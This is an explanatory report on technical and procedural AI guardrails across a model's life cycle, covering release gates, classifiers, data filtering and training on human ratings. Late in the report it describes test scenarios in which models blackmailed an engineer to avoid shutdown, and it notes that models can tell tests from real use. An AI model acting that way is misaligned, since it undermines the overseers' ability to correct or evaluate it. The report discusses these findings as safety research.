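# Technical and procedural guardrails across the AI life cycle

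## The life of an AI model, from training data to finished product

An AI guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI model or a product built on it. Guardrails can be technical, such as a filter that automatically blocks certain requests, or procedural, such as a review that staff must finish before a launch. Each guardrail applies at a particular stage of a model's life, which limits who can add it. For example, only the company that trains a model can choose its training data, and usually only the company that makes a product knows which records and software the model will connect to.

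A developer builds a model by gathering data, training the model on it and testing the result. The developer then releases the model, giving outsiders access to it. An adapter may change the model for a particular task, an integrator connects it to an application, and the finished product goes to its users. One organisation can play several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot.

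### Where the division comes from

These phases follow the *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), a briefing paper by IBM Consulting and the World Economic Forum, an international organisation for public-private cooperation. The paper belongs to a series by the AI Governance Alliance (2024), which began work in June 2023. The Forum has a technology centre at the Presidio in San Francisco, where it held a summit in April 2023. It published *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) that June.

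The framework covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks. It divides their life cycle into six phases: data management, building, release, adaptation, integration with an application, and use. It also defines four main actors. Model creators design, build and release the model, and model adapters tailor it to a task. Model users work with it directly through an interface the creator provides, while application users reach it through a product.

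Nobody on that list makes the product, so the integrator has to be added. The Forum left the implementation of specific applications outside the paper's scope, and the paper details guardrails only up to adaptation.

The Forum described its own account as "by no means exhaustive", and later writers have divided the process into more stages. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) has five stages for distribution alone and twelve for the running application. It gives updates their own stage because they can reach a product automatically, often with no manual review. Government bodies divide the process differently. GSA's *Understanding and managing the AI lifecycle*, a guide for US federal agencies, has three phases and warns that teams revisit each step many times. *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations*, from FDA, the US regulator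 of medicines and medical devices, has seven phases. The Presidio phases are coarse by comparison, but their boundaries fall roughly where a model passes from one party to another, which is where the power to inspect and alter it shifts.

### Collecting the data

A language model starts as a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developers clean this text, delete duplicates and put it into a standard form before training. They may also filter out private information, harmful content or examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

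Before training, guardrails apply to the dataset because no model exists yet. The developer can in principle inspect all the data, but there is too much for any person to read more than a small fraction. Outside firms often supply or label part of it. Later parties receive the model without the dataset, so they have to rely on the developer's description of the data. The European Union's AI law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the law.

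### Training

A model is a very large calculation. Text goes in as numbers, passes through many layers of simple connected units, and comes out as a prediction of the next piece of text. The strength of each connection is called a weight. The weights start out close to random. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction with the text that actually followed, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The model's resulting abilities are stored in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model.

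The first and largest round of training is pre-training, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second round, post-training, shapes the base model's behaviour. Much of this is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer might fine-tune a model on good answers to questions, or on a large body of radiological images if it will work with scans. Another method, reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm are correct, and penalises others. All these methods change the model's weights.

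During training, the developer holds the data, code and weights, and often the computers too, although some developers rent those. It can change any of them. It can also look at every weight, but this is of limited help. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (a term that covers the weights and a few similar numbers). Researchers still understand the inner workings of such models poorly, so developers learn what a model will do mostly by trying it out.

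### Testing

Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. The World Economic Forum counts testing as part of building a model and distinguishes validators, who work inside the organisation that made or adapted the model, from auditors, who come from outside and certify it.

The developer still holds the model at this point, so outside auditors can examine only what the developer lets them access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a model's test performance before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real conditions. One reason is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability.

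### Release

A developer can give outsiders access in two broad ways, with the Forum listing several degrees between fully closed and fully open.

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. Customers reach it over the internet through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. They send text and get text back. They can change their instructions and sometimes a few settings, but they cannot inspect the weights. The provider can record or refuse requests, and can replace or withdraw the model.

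With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People who download them have a complete working copy that they can run privately, study and retrain, though the training data may well remain secret. The developer can't take the copies back or see how people use them, and people with a copy can remove safeguards more easily than a hosted model's customers can. Downloading models is common. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, holds more than two million of them, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

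Documentation should accompany the model in both cases. The European Commission says that developers must give the companies building on their models information about intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the kind of data used in training. Some open-source models are exempt.

### Adaptation

An adapter modifies a released model for a particular task. How much of the model the adapter can see depends on how it was released. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the hosted version, in which the provider supplies the model and the computers for fine-tuning, and the customer supplies specialised data and expertise. Two firms have adapted OpenAI's models to legal work in this way. The adapted model then runs as an online service, and the customer never receives the weights it helped to change.

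An adapter with downloaded weights can go much further. In March 2026 Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, released a coding model called Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team took a strong general-purpose model and gave it more pre-training, then reinforcement learning. The resulting model has 1.04 trillion parameters. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, Anysphere disclosed only after the launch that it had started from Kimi, an earlier Moonshot model. At first, customers therefore had no official information about who had done the original training or on what data.

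Developers also retrain their own models after release. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which it had released three months earlier. The technique resembles an outside adapter's, but the law may treat the two differently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model's life cycle. An outside adapter takes on a model developer's duties only when the change uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so most adapters can alter a model's behaviour without taking on those duties.

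### Integration

A model must be built into a larger system before it becomes a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Assembling such a system is called integration. The integrator writes the standing instructions that accompany each request, decides who may use the product, and chooses what the model can read and do.

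Retrieval gives the model documents to consult. When a question arrives, a search program looks through a chosen collection, such as a company's internal database, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model then uses the question and the passages to produce its answer, without any change to its weights. An integrator can therefore correct an outdated document in minutes without retraining the model, although the model may still misread the new version.

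Tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, let the model act. The integrator describes the available tools to the model, which can then output a request to use one. Ordinary software carries out the request and passes the result back to the model. A system that repeats this loop to pursue a goal with little supervision is an AI agent. The integrator controls the software, and so decides which requests are carried out.

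A hypothetical hospital assistant has all these parts. It uses the hospital's own leaflets to answer patients' medication questions and the hospital's calendar to book appointments. Another company, which has never seen the calendar, developed the model using training data that the hospital has never seen.

Many systems also contain classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs or outputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless. Typically, a classifier gives each message a score, and the system blocks any message whose score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. The classifier can stop something harmless, which is a false block, or let something harmful through, which is a miss. A stricter threshold means fewer misses but more false blocks, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

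The tradeoff between catching harmful messages and letting harmless ones through is worse when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the harmless ones. It misses 5 harmful messages and blocks 99 harmless ones, so slightly more than half of the messages it blocks are harmless.

### Launch and use

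At launch, the integrator opens the product to users, who see an interface and answers and can change little beyond what they type. If the provider hosts the model, questions and answers may pass between the integrator's software and the provider's computers, so both companies handle them. If the integrator runs downloaded weights on its own machines, the original developer doesn't see the questions or answers.

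The system keeps changing as integrators collect feedback, fix faults and update documents, and the provider of a hosted model may replace the underlying model. Performance can also drift as people's questions become less like the data the developer used for training and testing. Someone has to watch for these changes, but no single party has all the knowledge needed to interpret them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users best understand what they will use a system for, but may not know about weaknesses found further up the supply chain.

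People commonly use "release" for two separate events. A developer releases a model when it first gives outsiders access to it. An integrator releases a product when it opens a finished application to users, though "launch" is a clearer word for this step. Published life cycles appear to disagree about when release happens because they use the word differently. The World Economic Forum puts release before adaptation and integration because it means release of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "deployment and release" after integration because it mainly covers the finished system at that stage, though it also distinguishes the two events.

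When one company develops a model and another integrates it into a product, the model's release usually comes first, because outsiders can hardly adapt or integrate a model they cannot access. Selected partners with early access may start before the release. A developer that puts a new model straight into its own chatbot may release and integrate it on the same day. More often, months separate the two steps, and the developer finishes its pre-release tests before anyone has chosen the eventual product's documents, tools and users. The integrator is responsible for testing that combination before launch.

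## What makes a guardrail technical or procedural

The World Economic Forum's Presidio framework distinguishes technical guardrails, which a tool or an automated system carries out, from procedural guardrails, which work only if people follow the processes and guidelines that an organisation has set. For example, a filter inside the finished product runs automatically on every message, while an integrator's test before launch protects people only if someone carries it out. The Forum adds that safe systems often need both kinds.

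The framework picks out two widely used guardrails for each of three phases:

| Guardrail | Phase | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) | Building | Find weaknesses before release |
| Training on human ratings of the model's answers | Building | Make the answers people prefer more likely |
| Transparent documentation | Release | Give adapters and users the facts about the model's data, design and limits |
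| Use restriction | Release | Keep the model to its intended purposes |
| Drift monitoring | Adaptation | Notice when performance moves away from what the adapter expects |
| Watermarking (adding a hidden pattern to outputs) | Adaptation | Let software recognise AI-generated content |

The placement is flexible. A developer can watermark a model earlier to mark ownership, for example, and can repeat red teaming in later phases.

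The Forum doesn't label any of the six guardrails as technical or procedural, and some are both, so readers can't reliably tell a guardrail's kind from its name. The Forum's advice on use restriction covers licences, which depend on users obeying them, and moderation tools that block a prompt automatically. Its advice on drift monitoring combines tracking software with response protocols for staff.

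### A test based on who must act

The Forum's definitions imply a working test for classifying guardrails. When harm will follow unless something intervenes, a guardrail is technical if a machine acts by itself and procedural if a person must do what a rule says.

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's AI assistant how much of a medicine to take. Software that blocks any dose that isn't in the hospital's leaflets is a technical guardrail. A rule that a pharmacist must read all answers about doses before they are sent is a procedural guardrail, even though the pharmacist reads them on a screen.

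Whether a guardrail is technical or procedural depends only on what its protection relies on when it is needed, because that determines how it can fail. People write the code for every filter and choose its threshold, and most office procedures run on software of some kind, so neither who made a guardrail nor whether it uses software settles the classification.

*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) adds a third kind, defining guardrails as technical, procedural and ethical boundaries on an AI system's behaviour. An ethical boundary is better understood as a reason for having a guardrail. A ban on discriminatory advice, for instance, still needs either software that blocks such advice or staff who check for it. The paper also separates safeguards applied during design, such as limits on data, from controls on the running system, such as human oversight. Both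 groups contain technical and procedural guardrails.

### Other ways of sorting

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They did the extraction by hand, after finding that language models sometimes invented, merged or left out entries. Their scheme has four categories:

| Category | Measures | Examples |
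|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | Testing, data governance, monitoring after launch |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management, board structure |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Documentation, incident reporting |
| Technical and security | 101 | Protection of weights, limits on model behaviour |
| Unclassified | 16 | "Safety culture", "avoiding hype" |

The operational category includes technical systems for responding to incidents, and the technical category includes processes for labelling content, so the 101 technical measures out of 831 are not a count of the automated ones. The counts also depend on how finely each document divided its advice, and one US government document supplied 203 entries. Saeri and colleagues caution that frequency does not necessarily indicate importance or adoption.

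Before settling on these categories, the team tried sorting guardrails by life-cycle phase, responsible party, risk addressed and stage of risk management. They also tried separating measures aimed at the model from measures aimed at human behaviour, which resembles the test above but sorts some measures differently. For example, an automatic limit on how many requests a user may send is aimed at human behaviour but enforced by software, while a manual check of training data is aimed at the model but done by people.

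The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists "technical and procedural considerations" for each of its seven life-cycle phases without saying which are which. The operations phase includes both drift detection and incident response, and the deployment phase includes logging, documentation and training. In *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care*, Tazbaz and Nicol suggest using the list as a playbook, with developers looking up the relevant standards, measurements and tools for each item. To judge whether data are suitable, for example, a developer might measure how well the data cover the population and run software that detects bias. The missing labels matter little because a single item can call for both kinds of guardrail. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft by IMDRF, an international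 group of device regulators, also goes through the life cycle step by step.

US health-data law has an older, three-part division. The statute requires "administrative, physical, and technical safeguards", according to the Federal Register's *Health Insurance Reform Security Standards* (2003). The resulting regulation, *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2003), defines all three. Administrative safeguards are the actions, policies and procedures for managing security measures and staff conduct. Physical safeguards protect buildings and equipment. Technical safeguards are "the technology and the policy and procedures for its use".

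The last definition includes procedures in the technical category. Its technical safeguards include automatic logoff, which ends an idle session without anyone's help, and a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency. Protection from malicious software falls under administrative safeguards. These categories may help a hospital divide the work between managers, building staff and computer staff, but they don't show which safeguards would still work without anyone supervising them.

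NIST, the US standards agency, had the same difficulty classifying security controls. Its catalogue used to label whole families of controls as management, operational or technical. The 2013 edition dropped the labels because many controls combine properties of several classes, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *NIST 800-53 and classes of controls*.

### Hard cases

Training on human ratings takes a lot of human labour, but that labour ends before release. When a user later asks for something harmful, no rater is involved in whether the model refuses. Under the test, this training is therefore a technical guardrail.

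Red teaming is procedural because it produces a list of faults, which prevents no harm until someone retrains the model, adds a filter or delays the release. It remains procedural when one language model writes the attacks on another, which the Forum describes as a newer way to save time, because people still have to act on the results. Saeri and colleagues found that different documents use "red teaming" for different actions by different parties. A developer that says it has red-teamed a model therefore tells readers little unless it also says who attacked what, and what it then changed.

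A licence that forbids medical use is also procedural. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it, and the model will still run. If the owner finds out, it can go to court. A provider that hosts the model can back up the same term with software that blocks medical questions, which adds a technical guardrail to the procedural one.

An approval button is harder to classify. Suppose an AI agent prepares a payment, and the software holds it until an employee presses "approve". The hold is automatic, but stopping a fraudulent payment depends on the employee noticing the fraud, so the protection against fraud is procedural.

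A monitor that pages an engineer is also part technical and part procedural, since software detects the fault and a person must deal with it. If nobody responds, the payment stays on hold, but the faulty system keeps running. Engineers call the first behaviour failing closed and the second failing open. The owner of the monitored system can make it fail closed by adding a technical guardrail behind the procedural one, such as an automatic shutdown after ten minutes without an answer.

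### A release system that demands signed evidence

In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (July 2026) describes a three-step process in which human approval is necessary but not sufficient for release.

1. Software assembles a release manifest, a file that identifies the exact model, its instructions and its tools. The manifest also records test results, unresolved problems, arrangements for monitoring and for returning to an earlier version, and an expiry date. It identifies files by their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Any change to a file will almost certainly change its code.
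2. A security approver and a safety approver, acting independently, add their digital signatures.
3. Admission software checks the manifest and compares it with the model that is waiting for release. If any check fails, the model stays offline.

The release rule is met only when all of its conditions hold. The signatures must be valid, the manifest must not have expired, and no blocking problem may remain open. Access controls, monitoring, rollback, security and approval must all be ready. Finally, the measured risk q must be no higher than a set limit β (q ≤ β) in each of six areas: cyberattack, dangerous materials, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment.

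Because every condition must hold, a good result in one area cannot make up for a bad one elsewhere. If the limit for fraud is 0.02 and a model scores 0.03, it stays offline even if it scores zero in the other five areas. Eslamimehr also proves that once a model is ineligible, lowering a limit, adding a blocking problem or letting the manifest expire cannot make it eligible.

Any material change to a released model cancels its admission, so the team must retest it and collect new signatures. After launch, the control software may disable tools, reduce usage limits or restore an approved earlier version, but it may not approve a release or otherwise change the limits.

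The gate is technical because the software automatically blocks an unready model from going live. Much of its evidence still comes from procedures, though. The software can confirm that a signature is genuine, but it cannot check whether the approver read the test results. Eslamimehr's security analysis does not cover attackers who trick authorised people.

SAGE is a specification, and its signing, review and rollback services have not run in a live product. Eslamimehr used a verification program to check a simplified model of the release process, with eight states and eleven possible transitions, and found that no release in the model becomes active without its prerequisites. This supports the logic of the rules but doesn't show how accurate the risk measurements would be or how carefully people would sign. The paper also reports an experiment with 84 test cases for each of ten language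 models, but it measured the models' answers and did not test the gate.

### Guardrails as chains

Most hard cases become clearer when split into four parts. A sensor picks up a signal, a rule defines what counts as a problem, a person or system decides whether the rule applies, and an action follows.

| Guardrail | Sensor | Rule | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Classifier scores the answer | Block scores above a threshold | Software | Software withholds the answer |
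| Paging monitor | Software measures the error rate | Page an engineer above a set rate | Engineer | Engineer repairs or stops the system |
| Approval button | Software detects a pending payment | Every payment needs approval | Employee | Software sends or cancels the payment |
| Licence | Owner hears of a forbidden use | Licence terms | Owner, then perhaps a court | Owner withdraws permission or sues |
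| SAGE gate | Tests and reviewers supply evidence | Limits and required signatures | Software | Software keeps the model offline |

Only the output filter runs from start to finish without a person, though people still have to set its threshold and keep it up to date. In the other rows, calling the whole guardrail technical or procedural hides the step most likely to fail.

A technical guardrail can also force people to carry out a procedural one. The 2013 NIST catalogue includes a control of this sort for information passing between computer systems. Organisations set up automatic filters where software can make the decision, and the system enforces a human review where it can't. A later edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, calls such an arrangement a "capability", which it defines as a combination of mutually reinforcing controls that work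 by technical, physical and procedural means.

A guardrail made up of several steps works only if every step works. Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of faults, the alert reaches an engineer in 98 percent of those cases, and the engineer then fixes the fault in time in 90 percent of them. The guardrail handles 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 84 percent of faults. Raising detection to 99 percent would bring the total to about 87 percent, while raising the engineer's success rate to 99 percent instead would bring it to about 92 percent. Teams that work only on detection may therefore miss larger gains from improving other steps.

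Sometimes the failure is in the detector itself. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 percent of admissions. Even a doctor who followed the response procedure perfectly would have received no warning about the patients it missed.

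### How technical guardrails fail

The sepsis program failed in the simplest way, by misclassifying cases. Filters for language models misclassify requests in both directions. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, reviewed 130 studies of AI governance and found that input and output filters often refuse harmless borderline requests. Attackers can also get past fixed filters by disguising or rewording a request.

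Unfamiliar cases are a common cause of these errors. A classifier learns from examples, so it is least reliable on inputs unlike those examples. Kandikatla and Radeljić describe image-reading models, trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned patients, that performed worse on darker skin. Such a model may have passed its tests if the test pictures also included few patients with darker skin. Watermark detectors have a related weakness, because paraphrasing a text can remove the pattern they detect.

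People can also switch a technical guardrail off. The NIST catalogue provides for administrators to enable, disable or reconfigure filters under conditions the organisation sets. They may need to do this when a filter blocks a new but legitimate type of file. The filter's protection therefore depends on a procedure for deciding who may turn it off and when.

Finally, the software may return no result. In the SAGE experiment, Eslamimehr used language models to score other models' answers, and only 449 of 1,588 scoring attempts succeeded. Such failures leave gaps in research data, but in a live product the integrator must decide beforehand whether an unscored answer goes to the user. Letting it through keeps the product working during an outage, but without the guardrail.

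### How procedural guardrails fail

People can skip a procedure, and they are most tempted to when it matters. Amin and colleagues write that developers who say they are committed to voluntary rules routinely bypass them when a release deadline is close. They also warn that under time pressure, assessments of a product's likely effects can turn into box-ticking, where the team completes the form but doesn't change the product as a result.

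Managers can waive a procedure too, sometimes properly. The US health-data rule marks some requirements as "addressable", including automatic logoff and the encryption of stored data. An organisation may omit one of these if it is not reasonable and appropriate for its setting, but it must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Reviewers can later examine and challenge the written explanation, whereas an informal exception leaves no record. The rule also requires organisations to sanction staff who fail to comply with security policies.

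Procedures can also fail while people are following them. Someone who must review hundreds of outputs an hour gets tired and may start approving them by reflex, which is especially important for AI agents. Documentation has a similar weakness, since a developer can publish a full account of a model's limits with no assurance that the people adapting the model will read it.

These lapses are hard to see from outside because a form signed after ten seconds looks the same as one signed after an hour's review. An engineer can test a filter by sending it a thousand known examples and counting its errors, but to test a reviewer, an organisation would have to slip in cases with known faults or compare decisions with later outcomes.

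### Comparing the two

Technical guardrails can work much faster and at a much larger scale than procedural ones. Suppose a product handles 200,000 messages a day and a careful review takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 6,700 hours, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. If a filter passes only 1 percent of messages to reviewers, eight or nine people can do the work, but nobody sees the harmful messages that the filter misses.

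Technical and procedural guardrails also incur costs at different times. A filter is expensive to develop and test, but then costs little per message, apart from maintenance. A review costs little to introduce but uses staff time on every case. Procedures are therefore well suited to rare decisions with large consequences, such as whether to release a model, but poorly suited to checking every sentence a chatbot produces.

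People are still better placed to judge many cases that the rule's author didn't foresee. A reviewer can ask why a request was made, call a colleague or notice that the rule itself is producing a bad result. SAGE sends a request to an authorised reviewer only when its detectors' results are too uncertain or two possible responses appear almost equally risky. If no review is authorised, the system fails closed by refusing the request and offering a safe alternative.

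Accountability usually requires a named person. US federal agencies use an "authorization to operate", which NIST defines as a senior official's decision to let a system run and to explicitly accept the risk. Software cannot take on that responsibility, but it can supply good evidence, because an automatic log may show exactly which rule blocked a message and when. The person accountable for a technical guardrail is whoever approved its threshold or disabled it. An organisation that never recorded those decisions will struggle to identify that person.

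Combining technical and procedural guardrails helps most when they fail for different reasons. Eslamimehr gives the arithmetic for guardrails that each have a chance to stop the same harm. If two guardrails each miss 5 percent of harmful cases independently, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. But if a shared cause defeats both in 1 percent of cases, the combined miss rate can reach 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25 percent, five times as high. Adding more guardrails with the same weakness cannot guarantee a rate below 1 percent.

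A human reviewer can miss the same messages that a filter misses, depending on how the review is designed. If reviewers see only the messages that the filter flagged, they cannot catch the ones it missed. If they see every message with the filter's verdict beside it, they may come to trust the verdict. Reviewers can find messages that the filter missed if they also receive a random sample of unflagged messages with the verdict hidden.

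## Guardrails in building: training data and training

A guardrail applied during building changes the model itself. Text that the developer leaves out of the training data is missing from every copy of the model, whereas an output filter has to run every time someone uses a product. The developer can also train the model to behave well with what it has learned from the rest of the data. Both methods are technical guardrails under the test above, but they depend on people to choose the data, decide what training rewards and notice when a training run goes wrong.

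### How data filtering works

Data filtering removes unwanted documents from a dataset before training. The developer first decides what the model should not learn. This is difficult because much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and legitimate applications. For example, a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Software cannot apply a vague ban on "dangerous biology", so the developer collects example documents that fall inside and outside the category.

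A program then scores every document. The method that takes the least computing is to count words from a list. A classifier trained on the examples can use the whole text to estimate the probability that the document belongs in the forbidden category. This is usually more accurate but takes more computing, which adds up over hundreds of millions of documents. A developer can avoid most of the extra computing by running the classifier only on documents that the word list flags.

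The developer also sets a cut-off, with the usual tradeoff between misses and false blocks. Wrongly discarding a training document often does less harm than wrongly blocking an answer to a user of a finished product, because other documents probably contain most of the same information. This gives the developer some reason to filter aggressively.

Next, the developer trains a model on the remaining documents. Deleting documents after training does not change the weights, so trying a different cut-off requires retraining. This is very expensive for a large model, so it is sensible to compare filters on small models first.

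Finally, the developer measures what the model has lost, ideally by comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Questions on the forbidden topic show whether the filter worked, and questions on related subjects, such as ordinary school biology, show what else it removed. Without the comparison, a low score on the forbidden topic might only mean that the model is weak at everything.

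### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). The models are small, with 6.9 billion parameters each, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many.

To build the filter, the team had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. The filter first flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. About 92 percent of the documents for the main part of pre-training passed this check. A classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents could then clear flagged documents that were harmless.

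The team tested a strict filter, which removed every document that the word list flagged, and a looser one, which used the classifier in the last stage of pre-training to choose which flagged documents to remove. In that stage, the strict filter removed 9.36 percent of documents and the looser one 4.96 percent, so the classifier labeled nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computing as the training did.

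To measure the loss, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written to be close to dangerous knowledge without being hazardous. Picking the longest of the four answers was correct 46 percent of the time, so a model without the relevant knowledge could still score above chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others.

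The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice version, but still worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over about 10,000 steps (updates to the weights). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this tampering as models protected by the post-training methods in the study. Earlier post-training safeguards had given way within several hundred steps. Filtering probably holds up better because post-training mostly suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

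That resistance is most valuable for open-weight models, whose developers can't add a filter later. But the attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the experiment does not show what a patient attacker with a larger budget could do. A different attack, which altered the models' internal signals directly, was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the harder version.

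Filtering also could not stop a model from using information that someone gave it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions and supplied each with a summary of a research paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they had learned to read from the rest of their training, even though they had never learned the biology.

Another method, circuit breaking, did better on this test. It trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal signals, and the trained models could no longer pick out the answer even when it was in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against a wider range of attacks than either method alone. No combination protected against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

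O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a dangerous document, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the person needs help to understand the document.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could train a model without dual-use knowledge and then let trusted researchers connect it to a database that other customers can't reach. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), researchers at Anthropic studied a related method that confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules of a model, which an operator can switch on or off.

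### Filtering out hacking skills

Moonshot used filtering on a far larger model and got a smaller effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model of that name became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the skill to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security-related text in the mid-training data (mid-training is a late stage of pre-training that uses more specialised data). It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

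The company then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 percent for the earlier Kimi K3, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

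Without the filter, the new training would have raised the score by about 57 points. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or roughly a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker with several possible targets could move on to another after a failure.

Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it relies heavily on ordinary programming skills. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of facts from a specialised literature, which a filter can find and remove. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read code, guess how it will behave, run something and interpret the error, and a good programming assistant needs the same skills. Moonshot's test also gave the model much of the information it needed, somewhat like the test that supplied research summaries.

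The stage at which data is removed also matters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so removing data from the later training could not erase what K3 had already learned. The two cases differ in model size, test and stage of training, so they can't prove that filtering works better on facts than on skills. But they suggest that a developer should expect less from filtering when the dangerous ability is close to one it wants to keep.

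Moonshot aimed only "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test and the best closed models were stronger. It also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software. Maier calls the argument serious but notes that 81 percent is a high score for a model anyone can download. By that score, the filter met Moonshot's aim but left the model a capable hacking tool.

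### Training on human ratings

Filtering training data limits what a model can learn but has little effect on how it answers. Developers can't remove medicine from a general-purpose model just because some medical answers would be dangerous, so they have to train the model to give safer ones.

The most familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, following the developer's instructions. The developer collects many such choices and uses them to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a numerical score. A standard formula connects the scores to the raters' choices:

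P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts raters will choose A half the time. If A scores 2 points higher, it predicts they will choose A 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' actual choices.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without it, the language model may drift towards odd answers that score well only because of mistakes in the reward model.

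The reward model applies a limited number of human judgements to a very large number of answers, so it also spreads the raters' mistakes. If raters tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, training will make the model more confident. A reward model is also unreliable in situations the raters never saw.

Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas in the tests Claude was an agent that could send emails and use other tools. The researchers think it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test,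 the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The reward model didn't help much either. When the team used its scores to select good examples for further training, the results were worse than when a language model selected them. The researchers believe that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in that setting.

### Training on written principles

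A developer can also write down principles for the behaviour it wants and use a language model to apply them. The model might compare two answers against the principles, in place of a human rater, or rewrite a poor answer to follow them. The developer then trains on the results. People can read and dispute a written principle much more easily than a hundred thousand separate ratings. The method still relies on a model to interpret the principles, and errors in its interpretation can end up in the training data.

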